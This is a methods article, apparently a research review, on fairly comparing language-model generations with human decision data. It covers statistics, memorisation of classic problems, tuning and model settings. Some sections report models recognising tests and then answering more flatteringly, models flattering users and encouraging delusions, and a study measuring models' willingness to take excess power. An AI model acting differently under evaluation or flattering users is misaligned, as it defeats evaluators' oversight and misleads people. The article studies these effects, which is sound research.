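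Some studies also use a language model to classify the answers or explanations, which adds error from the choice of that model and its prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring this error made standard errors 53 to 70 percent too small, so the correct margins of error were about two to three times as wide. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because the calculated margin shrinks while the error from using a single classifying prompt stays the same.

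### Thirty runs are not thirty people

Repeated runs show how precisely researchers know one model's behaviour under one prompt, but they don't reproduce the differences between people. Suppose 60 percent of people always gamble and the rest never do. If 30 people each face ten gambles, their average gambling rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/30), or 9 percentage points, because each person's ten answers are identical and add no more information than one. A model that gambles at random 60 percent of the time gives 300 independent answers in 30 runs of the same ten gambles, so its standard error is only 2.8 points.

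Lin gives the example of a study that treats 1,000 runs of one model as 1,000 participants. Its margin of error would be far too narrow for a claim about a population. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) notes that when a model gives the same answer every time, researchers can't calculate a standardised effect size, because this requires dividing by the variation in the answers, which is zero.

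The human rate is also uncertain, even when the models' rates are exact. If the 58 percent in the earlier example came from 100 people, its standard error is about 5 points. With the gamble listed first, the older model gambles at 60 percent and the newer one at 62, so the older one is closer only if the true human rate is below 61 percent, which a sample of 100 people can't establish. With the sure option first, the midpoint between the models' rates is 50 percent, still less than two standard errors from 58. Running the models more times wouldn't help in either case. The human noise floor describes the same uncertainty for a single model's score.

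### Resampling problems, prompts and people together

A margin of error should reflect everything that could have turned out differently. Bootstrapping can combine the sources as follows:

1. Draw as many problems as the study used, at random and with replacement. Keep all versions of a problem together, and use the same problems for both models.
2. Draw prompt variants in the same way, again using the same ones for both models.
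3. Draw people, keeping all of each person's answers together, and recalculate the human choice rates.
4. Draw runs separately for each model, problem and prompt.
5. Calculate each model's distance from the new human rates, and subtract one distance from the other.
6. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

If the range for the difference between the two models' distances includes 0, the study hasn't shown which model is closer to people. Drawing the same problems, prompts and people for both models matters because a problem that is hard for both then affects both distances, and its effect partly cancels out in the difference.

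Two options can appear in only two orders, so researchers can test both and average the results rather than treat order as randomly sampled. Paraphrases should be treated as randomly sampled, because the five or ten wordings in a study represent many others that it could have used.

Bootstrapping also can't make up for having too few problems. Resampling three problems can produce only ten different draws, ignoring order, and one of those is the original set, so the resulting range would have little meaning even if it looked precise.

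### Many comparisons

A study that tests enough differences will find some by chance. With the usual 5 percent threshold, 20 independent tests of models that don't differ have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The section on risk describes a comparison of four GPT models with people on nine measures. That comparison involved 36 tests, so about two would be significant by chance even if every model matched people exactly.

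The simplest correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a 5 percent threshold becomes 0.14 percent. This makes false claims of a difference less likely, but it also makes real differences easier to miss. If researchers treat the lack of a significant difference as a match, they are then more likely to call a model human-like when it isn't.

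Picking the best model from a long list causes a similar problem, even without a significance test. If 20 models are equally close to people and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best score will on average be about 9 points too good. The model that scores as most human-like in a large comparison will therefore tend to score worse on a retest.

Cummins's other study shows how easily this happens. In it, 85 people answered two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about feelings towards Black and white Americans, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.26. Among 252 set-ups of nine models, those with usable results gave correlations from −0.40 to 0.78.

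Cummins then repeatedly split the people in half and checked whether each set-up came closer to the correlation in one half than the other half of the people did. On average, 45 percent of the set-ups did, so a typical one was slightly worse than a small sample of people. But in 99.7 percent of the splits, at least one set-up came closer than the people did. A researcher who reported only the best set-up could therefore almost always claim that a model was better than human data.

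In one such split, Cummins chose the set-up that best matched the first half of the people. It gave a correlation of 0.169 for that half, almost exactly the human value of 0.165, but −0.02 for the other half, where the human value was 0.357. In the same check on the election survey, with 500 people, the best set-up's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

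## Could a newer model look unbiased because it has learned the test?

Researchers can misread the cause of a difference between two model generations even when it appears under every prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports that on a problem like the one about Linda, GPT-3.5 made the conjunction error 18 times out of 20, and people made it 10 times out of 20. The leading models tested by Bini and colleagues never made the error on that study's conjunction question. Those models may reason better than GPT-3.5, but the Linda problem appears in so many textbooks that they may have learned its answer instead.

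Post-training may also have discouraged this one visible error without removing the underlying tendency, or the model may recognise a psychology test and answer it differently from an ordinary question. Conversely, a model that has learned the published results may reproduce human errors and look more human than it is.

| Possible cause | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| The model reasons better | It also solves rewritten problems, including ones where the famous answer is wrong |
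| It has learned the item and its answer | It does well on published items, but not on rewritten ones or on tests published after its training ended |
| Post-training discouraged the visible error | The base version makes the error, or indirect measures still detect the bias |
| It recognises a test | Its answers change when the prompt names the study or disguises it |
| It has learned the human results | It resembles people on famous experiments but not on new ones |

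More than one of these can apply to the same error.

### Rewritten problems

A *rewritten problem* has the same logical structure as a classic one but different content and numbers, so a model that has only memorised the classic answer should fail on it. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found this pattern in Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev chose the correct answer to a well-known conjunction problem in all 500 responses, but chose the wrong answer to an edited version in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 percent.

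This looks like memorisation, but the evidence comes from only one pair of problems. In 15,000 more responses to 30 conjunction tasks, Jev broke the rule 54 percent of the time, and its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers. The edited version may therefore have been hard for Jev because of its wording rather than its novelty. Jev also solved three rewritten reflection puzzles in every response, so it doesn't always need familiar wording.

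Testing people on both the classic and the rewritten problems helps to separate the effect of a model's memory from a difference in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 98 percent of the classic problems right and 80 percent of the rewritten ones, while people who have seen neither version get 40 and 30 percent. People also find the rewritten problems harder, so memory may explain only part of the model's 18-point drop.

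GPT-4's success on Hagendorff and Fabi's newly written puzzles could come from training on the same type of puzzle, though not from memorised answers alone. In the first version of the study, putting 45 solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's share of correct answers from 10.5 to 77.5 percent. ChatGPT got 79.5 percent without any examples. Training a model on many such puzzles might bring a similar improvement without making it reason better in general.

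It's also unclear how different a rewritten problem has to be. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) makes a very small change, renaming Linda as Bob in a worked example shown to the model. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that minor variations on a familiar task may still count as contamination. Ge and colleagues' gambles are a borderline case. To reduce the risk of memorisation, the team made them similar but not identical to classic ones. However, one of the three pairs, a 33 percent chance of 100 against a 34 percent chance of 96, is a Kahneman and Tversky problem with both amounts divided by 25.

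Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new conjunction problems to test models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. One describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher. GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2 percent. That is an error only if the model puts the chance that he drives a long-haul truck, whether or not he belongs to a club, below 2 percent. Jhang asked for the two estimates both together and in separate sessions. Separate sessions are the stricter test because the two statements never appear side by side, so the model is less likely to recognize the puzzle.

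### When the famous answer is wrong

A rewritten problem usually keeps the original trick, so a model can still do well by expecting a trick. *The Riddle Riddle* removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. One riddle asks what the end of Christmas is if the end of the year is December 31. The answer is the letter "s", but changing "what" to "when" makes it December 25.

| | Original riddles solved | Versions without the trick solved |
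|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 30% |

Two of the three models did much worse than people on the altered riddles. All three would have looked far better than people at this kind of reasoning if they had been tested only on the original versions.

The study also tested whether models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40 percent of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly, and Gemini solved three times as many of the altered ones as Claude. A model that has memorised a riddle therefore doesn't necessarily give the old answer.

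A newer generation sometimes fixes this problem. Gemini's Pro tier improved from 48 to 91 percent on the altered riddles, while GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro may reason more flexibly than its predecessor, or it may have learned from examples of this failure. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, describe how often people share such failures online. They tested 11 models on 25 famous puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did worse than people on the altered ones, often repeating a memorised solution that no longer fitted.

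### Has the model seen the test?

Direct proof of contamination is rare because most developers keep their training data secret, as *Deflating Deflationism* points out. Researchers instead look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers, but these can mislead. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna a quiz in which one of four options was the exact text of a published item and the others were altered copies. The model favoured the exact text on 47.2 percent of 200 items, against 25 percent expected from guessing. It also scored 47.2 percent on 200 unpublished control items, so it was probably responding to the style of the unaltered text rather than remembering it.

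Changing the wording of a test can also reveal whether a model has memorized it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) asked six models knowledge questions in their original wording, in a paraphrase and in an indirect form. Most models did worse as the wording moved further from the original, with average drops of about 20 points in law and ethics. Indirect questions may also be harder to understand, so the drop isn't a pure measure of memorization either.

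Tests published after a model's training ended avoid much of this uncertainty, as do questions about future events, such as the 2028 election questions that Imannezhad and colleagues put to GPT-5. But a test stays new only until developers collect their next round of training data. A model trained in 2025 may have seen a problem published in 2024, while a model trained in 2023 could not have, so reusing the same test can favour the newer model.

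### Recognising a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Nine leading models scored up to 0.83 on it, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score (AUROC) is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models' measured ability to tell the two apart depends on how researchers ask the question and which model wrote the transcripts.

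*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models instead of asking them whether a prompt was a test. A simple classifier could use that activity to tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger recognition in larger models, which suggests that newer and larger models may recognise tests more often.

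Neither recognition score shows that a model changes its answers during a test. Personality surveys provide more direct evidence. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item questionnaire, one question at a time or several at a time. When the models saw several questions at once, they described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less anxious.

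When given ten questions instead of one, GPT-3.5's answers shifted by 0.48 human standard deviations and GPT-4's by 1.06. Llama 2's shifted by 0.18 and Llama 3's by 0.98. Newer models were also better at identifying the survey. Given five questions, GPT-4 and Llama 3 recognised it more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for GPT-3.5.

Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey affected its answer to a single question about as much as showing it five questions at once. This supports the view that the model gives more flattering answers because it recognises the test, rather than just to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Paraphrasing the questions didn't remove the effect, so memorised answers are unlikely to be the main cause.

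Changing the question format can reduce this bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026), nine models chose between pairs of statements that sounded about equally good, instead of rating each statement separately, and their answers became much less flattering. Flattering answers also affect simulation tests. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), three models imitating American survey respondents gave more socially desirable answers than the respondents had.

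These studies concern surveys, but the same effect could make a model look more generous in an economic game than it would be in ordinary use. A question about sharing money, unlike one about a gamble, has an obviously flattering answer.

### Learning the human results

Recognising an experiment can also make a model look more human. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic experiments with and without naming them in the prompt, using both textbook and invented content. In the conformity experiment, the model says which line matches another after several other participants give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group.

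OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt called it a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, the model conformed 83 percent of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer and then overriding it. With invented content, the rate was 39 percent. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to two Llama models.

gpt-oss-120B also showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the effect. The table shows how much more often the model chose the sure option when outcomes were described as gains rather than losses. Bose puts the difference for humans at about 50 percentage points.

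| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook scenario | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented scenario | 2 points | 79 points |

A model that had memorised only the textbook result should show a larger effect in the textbook scenario. But gpt-oss-120B showed a smaller effect there, so it may have learned the general pattern that framing experiments are supposed to produce. However, there was only one scenario of each kind, and a model may simply treat an experiment's name as an instruction. Giving an experiment the wrong name would help to show whether the model recognises the experiment or just follows the name, but Bose didn't test this.

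Llama 3.3 70B gave clearer signs of memorisation. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and also described the model as agreeable, the model conformed 46 percent of the time with textbook content and 4 percent of the time with invented content. In Imperatrice and colleagues' study, Jev's probabilities showed a similar split between the classic framing problem and an edited version. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points on the classic problem, the direction seen in people, but lowered it by 11 points on the edited version. Neither change would have been visible from Jev's choices alone, because it chose the sure option at least 97 percent of the time under every description.

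Memorised human results could also explain why Claude Sonnet 5 matched people on Weatherhead and colleagues' established reflection test but not on their new one. Two other models did about equally well on both tests, so memorisation is at most a partial explanation of the study's results.

Memorizing published results can't explain every match between models and people. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a study in which a model predicted 476 experimental effects. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the human results, and it did well even on studies that were not public when it was trained. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* notes that models often produce larger effects than people do, and sometimes find effects where the original study found none. A model that remembered those null results should reproduce them, so the models that don't may instead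 have learned that published experiments usually find an effect.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) concludes that psychologists should not use models as participants, because the models failed to generalise as people do. The 476 predictions suggest that this conclusion is too strong when the aim is to estimate average effects, but they don't show that a model would decide as people do in a new situation.

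### Biases that direct questions miss

Post-training may remove a bias from a model's direct answers without removing it elsewhere. Most of the evidence for this concerns race and gender. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted a psychological test of how strongly people associate groups with good or bad qualities, and found biased associations in models that looked unbiased on ordinary tests.

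In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), models with more parameters and more training data showed less stereotyping when asked about it directly but more on indirect measures. Training the models to follow human values reduced the direct bias but had little effect on the indirect bias. Researchers who asked only direct questions would therefore conclude that larger models were less biased.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. When a prompt used "black" and "white" ambiguously, the post-trained model was 52.2 percent less likely than the base model to interpret them as races. The paper argues that a model can't apply what it has learned about avoiding racial bias when it doesn't recognize race. The training that improved the model's direct answers seems to have increased its indirect bias.

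These results don't show that models conceal ordinary decision biases such as loss aversion. Most decision biases carry no social stigma, so developers have less reason to train against them. An indirect measure can detect an association that never affects a decision, so it should only supplement a test of decisions.

### Judging character from faces

Newer models still show some biases, even embarrassing ones. People tend to judge competence and trustworthiness from faces, although these judgments have little or no basis in reality. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed models 30 pairs of computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had altered the faces so that one in each pair would look more competent to people.

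Lehr and colleagues asked the models to say which of two people was more competent, or to recommend one of them as a university president, startup founder or pension manager. They counted how often the models picked the more competent-looking face.

| | Competence | Recommendations | Recommendations, most similar faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
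| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

GPT-5 was more biased than GPT-4o on both tasks, and the gap was larger in the recommendations. Better vision may explain some of the increase, because GPT-5 was also more consistent on the most similar faces. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o could clearly tell the most different faces apart. With those faces, GPT-4o named the expected person as more competent 98 percent of the time but recommended that person only 89 percent of the time, while GPT-5 recommended the expected person every time.

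Lehr and colleagues estimate from earlier ratings of the same faces that people would pick the expected face about 63 percent of the time on the competence task. GPT-5's stronger bias therefore put it further from people than GPT-4o was. The estimate is rough because the raters judged faces one at a time instead of choosing between them. The models also had to choose one face and were told to trust their instincts when unsure, which probably strengthened their bias.

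Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. When Lehr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to identify the faces and their source, it never could, although failing to name a source doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen it. When GPT-4o was shown photographs of monkeys that people had rated as nice or mean, it picked the nice-looking monkey as more trustworthy in 66 percent of 150 trials. Its training data are unlikely to contain such judgments.

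### Deliberate tuning

Lehr and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models against well-known biases such as racism and sexism but not against less familiar ones. They point to earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated professions but didn't favour male candidates for those jobs. This result fits their explanation, but the explanation is an inference from the model's behaviour.

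Developers say in general terms that they train against harmful and prejudiced answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model to follow written principles, which is different from training it on the bat-and-ball puzzle or the Linda problem. Hagendorff and Fabi think it unlikely that OpenAI tuned ChatGPT and GPT-4 on reflection puzzles, and more likely that it trained them in step-by-step reasoning generally. They couldn't check, because OpenAI hadn't published the technical details.

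Better reasoning is also the best-supported explanation for why simple puzzle errors have disappeared, since newer models solve new puzzles too. Ge and colleagues' comparison of paired open models supports the same explanation for gambles, as the versions trained for mathematical reasoning came closer to maximising payoffs. Both results could occur without a developer targeting a particular bias. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show that post-training changed an error, but not that anyone intended the change.

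*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites documents in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report test recognition in their own models. The documents use different measures. Some track what a model represents internally and others track what it says or does, so the figures can't show which developer's models recognise tests most often.

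## How should a fair comparison of two generations be set up?

The right settings depend on the purpose of the comparison. A company about to upgrade wants to know what its users will get, so it should run each model with its default settings. A researcher who wants to know what the new training changed should give both models the same settings, as far as the developer allows.

The two approaches can give very different answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* provides an example, although it measures safety rather than resemblance to people. The researchers trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions. One copy was trained only on good advice, while 75 percent of the answers used for the other were subtly harmful. Both copies then answered questions about whether they would take more resources or power than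 a task needed. With reasoning on, the copy trained on harmful advice gave the safe answer 1.2 percentage points less often than the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Users who left reasoning on would have noticed almost none of the large change that the training had made.

The two comparisons are easy to mix up by accident. According to Anthropic's guide to switching models, a request with no thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 and with thinking on Claude Opus 5. Someone who changes only the model's name in a script therefore changes both the training and the reasoning stage. The result shows the effect of the upgrade, but not which of the two changes caused it. Huang and colleagues ran every model in BehaviorBench with its default settings, so their comparisons between generations also measure the upgrade as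 a whole.

Defaults also depend on how people reach the model. Researchers usually use an API, which lets programs send requests to the model, while most people use a chat app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and graded how often the models flattered the user or encouraged delusions. In the app, GPT-4o did this about three times as often as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o did it nearly twice as often as in the app, while GPT-5 did it somewhat less often. An API test would therefore have made GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o look about twice as large as it was for app users.

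### What to match and what to vary

**Tier.** A difference between tiers can be mistaken for a difference between generations, as with OpenAI's mini and nano models in the cooperation study. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of Americans on 116 short moral stories, and found that each developer's larger models matched people less closely than its smaller ones. Following a developer's upgrade advice can change the tier. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4.1, the largest model of its generation, with GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model. A company planning to follow this advice should test Luna, but a researcher studying the effects of training should choose a higher-tier GPT-6 model.

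**Reasoning effort.** *Sparks of Rationality* found that thinking models maximise expected gains unless the prompt tells them to do something else, and Ge and colleagues found a similar split between reasoning and conversational models. Comparing an older model without reasoning to a newer one with it will therefore often show a move away from human decisions, whatever else has changed. Researchers should record how many tokens each answer used and try several effort levels. Matching the level isn't enough, because Anthropic changed how many tokens each level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Even a little reasoning can change the results, as in the medical-advice study, where a few hundred tokens hid most of the effect of the harmful training.

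Developers increasingly fix the temperature. The table shows what researchers could control in some recent models, according to Anthropic's guide and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

| | Running without reasoning | Changing the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not possible | Not possible |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Possible | Only without reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Possible, and the default | Not possible |
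| Claude Opus 5 | Possible at effort levels up to "high" | Not possible |

OpenAI's restriction also covers token probabilities, so researchers can't read them from a GPT-6 model while it is reasoning. If one model has a fixed temperature, it is usually best to leave the other at its default and run both many times. Anthropic notes that even a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical answers.

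Changing one setting can also require changing another. Sun and colleagues ran Qwen 3 at a temperature of 0 with thinking off and 0.6 with thinking on, so the two modes they compared also differed in temperature.

**System prompt and tools.** The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, should be the same for both models or absent. Even the same prompt can affect them differently. For example, Anthropic advises developers moving to Opus 5 to remove instructions to double-check work, because the model already does so and the instructions make it check too much. A model with web search could look up the published results of a classic experiment, so a matched comparison should turn search off. A test of what users will get should leave search on if users will have it.

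A limit on output length can cut off answers to some problems more often than others. On Opus 5, the limit covers thinking as well as the visible answer, so a limit that was ample for Opus 4.8 may stop Opus 5 before it decides. In the medical-advice study, the reasoning model sometimes used all 8,000 tokens without answering. The researcher asked again up to three times and counted these failures separately. Omitting them without saying so would bias the choice rates if the model fails most often on difficult problems.

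### Snapshots and silent changes

A model's name may cover several snapshots that decide differently. The Moral Machine is an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave such dilemmas to 52 models at their default settings. For each of nine features, such as a person's age, they estimated how much the feature changed the chance that the model would spare someone. They then calculated each model's distance from people as

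distance = √[Σ (a_M − a_H)²],

where a_M is a feature's effect on the model's choices, a_H is its effect on people's, and the sum runs over the nine features.

GPT-3.5 changed considerably between snapshots from March 2023 to January 2024. A positive number in the table means a preference for sparing the named group.

| | GPT-3.5, earlier | GPT-3.5, later | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| People obeying the law | 0.7 | about 0 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
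| Women rather than men | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fit rather than unfit people | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Humans rather than pets | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

GPT-3.5's overall distance from people stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 even though its judgments changed. It moved closer to people on gender and fitness and further away on pets, while on the law it went from well above the human figure to about equally far below it. GPT-4's judgments barely changed over the same period, and its distance stayed between 0.6 and 0.8. Judged by distance alone, both models would have looked stable. Studies that track a model over time should therefore report the separate effects as well as the overall distance.

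Updates did not consistently bring models closer to people. GPT-4o, at 0.9 to 1.0, was slightly further from people than GPT-4. One snapshot of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an effect of −0.7, and the next favoured pedestrians just as strongly, while people only slightly preferred pedestrians. Larger open models tended to be closer to people, the opposite of the pattern in the study of moral stories, so the effect of tier probably depends on the test. All these prompts labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". Other labels have reversed models' preferences in moral dilemmas, so some of the differences between snapshots might change with another prompt.

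Earlier work had already found large changes in models that kept the same name. According to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer opinion surveys, which matters to anyone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents.

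Unlike those dated snapshots, other changes are very hard to trace. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days. The second run each day used an identical prompt, which showed how much answers varied by chance. On a scale from −5 to 5, two same-day ratings of a presidential action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot.

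Three changes in the services stood out against this variation. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date, and its ratings shifted on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Mistral's chatbot changed mid-month, and its ratings 25 days apart then differed by about 1 point, more than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that typically separate two companies' chatbots on the same day.

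The model behind an API name can also change. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API name twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had reversed. The name ended in "latest", which lets the developer change the model behind it. A dated name is safer, although some undated names are fixed too, including Claude Opus 5's. Even fixed weights can give slightly different results on different machines. In the medical-advice study, an unchanged model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Alternating requests between the two generations over the same days keeps such shifts from looking like a difference between models.

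### What disappears when a model retires

Developers also remove old models, often before anyone has compared them with the newest ones. OpenAI plans to end access to GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and to GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, while previews may get only two weeks. But the schedule lists only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after the shutdown.

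Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company will give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when they are retired. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus, the leading Claude model in Bini and colleagues' study of beliefs and preferences, in January 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring a retired model back, but this doesn't help researchers who need the model now.

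A study should therefore save enough for others to compare its results with models that don't exist yet:

- the exact model name in each request and response, with the date and time
- the full prompt, including the system prompt and the order of the options
- every setting, including those left at their defaults
- every raw answer, including refusals and failures, with its token count and any token probabilities
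- the individual human responses, with the instructions people saw
- the scoring code and the analysis plan.

Researchers need to decide in advance whether to request summaries of the model's reasoning, because recent Opus models omit the reasoning text unless the request asks for it, and nobody can recover it later. With open-weight models, researchers can also keep the weights and the software that ran them, which makes an exact rerun much more likely.

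### A complete study

Suppose researchers want to compare GPT-4.1, a conversational model, with a GPT-6 model on choices under risk. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so GPT-6 Sol is a better choice. The tiers don't match perfectly, because GPT-4.1 was the top model of its generation and Sol ranks below Astra. The study needs three conditions:

| Condition | Model | Reasoning | Temperature |
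|---|---|---|---|
| Older | GPT-4.1 | None | 1 |
| Newer, matched | GPT-6 Sol | Off | 1 |
| Newer, default | GPT-6 Sol | Default effort | Set by OpenAI |

Comparing the second condition with the first shows how the models differ when neither reasons at length, but not which part of the training caused the difference. Comparing the third with the first shows what changes when a developer upgrades and uses the default settings. None of the conditions shows what people get in the ChatGPT app.

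**Problems.** The main set has 300 rewritten problems, each based on a different published gamble, so that a model can't match people simply by recalling published answers. A second set contains the 60 best-known originals, to check whether a model has learned the published results. Both sets should include some problems where most people choose the option with the higher expected value and some where they don't, because a model that always chooses that option would look unlike people if it were tested only on famous anomalies.

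**People.** The researchers recruit 1,000 adults from one defined population, such as the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each person answers 36 of the 360 problems, so each problem gets 100 answers, and no one sees both the original and rewritten versions of the same problem. Participants answer in the same month that the models are tested, see the same text as the models, and can win real money on one randomly chosen problem. Models can't be given this incentive, so the researchers should also give a small group of people hypothetical payoffs to see how much real money changes their choices.

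Both people and models get each problem in six versions, which combine three wordings with two option orders. In each model condition, the model answers every version 20 times, for a total of 120 answers per problem. The prompt asks what "you" would choose and allows only the letter of an option as the visible answer, so no second model has to classify the replies.

**Score.** The researchers publish the score before collecting any data. A suitable score, D, is the mean squared error over the 300 rewritten problems, minus the average error added by random variation in the runs and the human sample. A model that matched the population's rates exactly should then score about 0. Resampling the people shows how far from 0 its score could fall by chance, which is the human noise floor for this study. If both models score within that range, the researchers can't rank them from this study.

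The researchers should also report the score a coin toss would get, the correlation with human choice rates and the spread of the model's choices. These help explain the result but don't replace it.

### How to read the result

The main result is

change = D_newer − D_older.

A negative change means the newer model is closer to people. The researchers also decide in advance which changes are too small to matter. A margin of 0.01 is reasonable here. If a model typically misses the human rate by 20 percentage points, D is 0.04, and a change of 0.01 would lower the typical miss to about 17 points or raise it to about 22.

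Researchers compute the interval around the change by resampling problems, prompts, people and runs together. To show that a change is small, they usually use a 90 percent interval, because they test each side of the margin separately at the 5 percent level. The table shows three possible outcomes for either comparison.

| Change (90% interval) | How to read it |
|---|---|
| −0.025 (−0.031 to −0.019) | The newer model is closer to people, by more than the margin |
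| 0.001 (−0.005 to 0.007) | No meaningful change, because the whole interval lies within 0.01 of zero |
| 0.008 (0.002 to 0.014) | The newer model is further from people, but perhaps by too little to matter |

An interval that included both zero and values beyond the margin would leave the matter open.

The matched and default comparisons may give different results. Suppose the matched comparison gives the result in the second row of the table, and the default comparison gives a change of 0.03 with an interval well above the margin. In that case, the new training has made little difference to the score when the model answers directly, but the reasoning stage moves the model further from people. A researcher simulating people could turn reasoning off, but someone who upgraded without changing any settings would get a model less like people.

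The width of the interval depends mainly on how much the change varies from problem to problem. If the standard deviation of the change, including random variation, is 0.06, then 300 problems give a standard error of 0.06/√300, or about 0.0035. The study would then have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a true change of 0.01, and about the same chance of showing no meaningful change if the true change is zero. The researchers should check the 0.06 figure with a small pilot study before deciding on the number of problems.

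### What to keep when money is short

In this design, paying participants costs much more than running the models. Paying 1,000 people $24 an hour for 15 minutes each comes to $6,000, before platform fees and the bonuses for real gambles. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. If GPT-6 Sol costs the same, and each request uses 300 input tokens and 1,000 reasoning tokens, the 43,200 answers in the default condition would cost about $460. The same number of answers without reasoning would cost around $35. With 5,000 reasoning tokens per answer, the default condition would cost about $2,200, so the number of runs affects the budget more when the model is expensive.

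bin Ahmad and Takemoto faced this problem and cut the number of dilemmas from 50,000 for most models to 10,000 for many newer ones and 5,000 for OpenAI's o1. Using a tenth as many dilemmas makes random error about three times as large, but that is often acceptable when the original number was so high. Cutting from 300 problems to 60 would do more harm here. The 90 percent interval would extend almost 0.013 on either side of the estimate, so it could never fit within the margin of 0.01, and the study could never show that nothing meaningful had changed.

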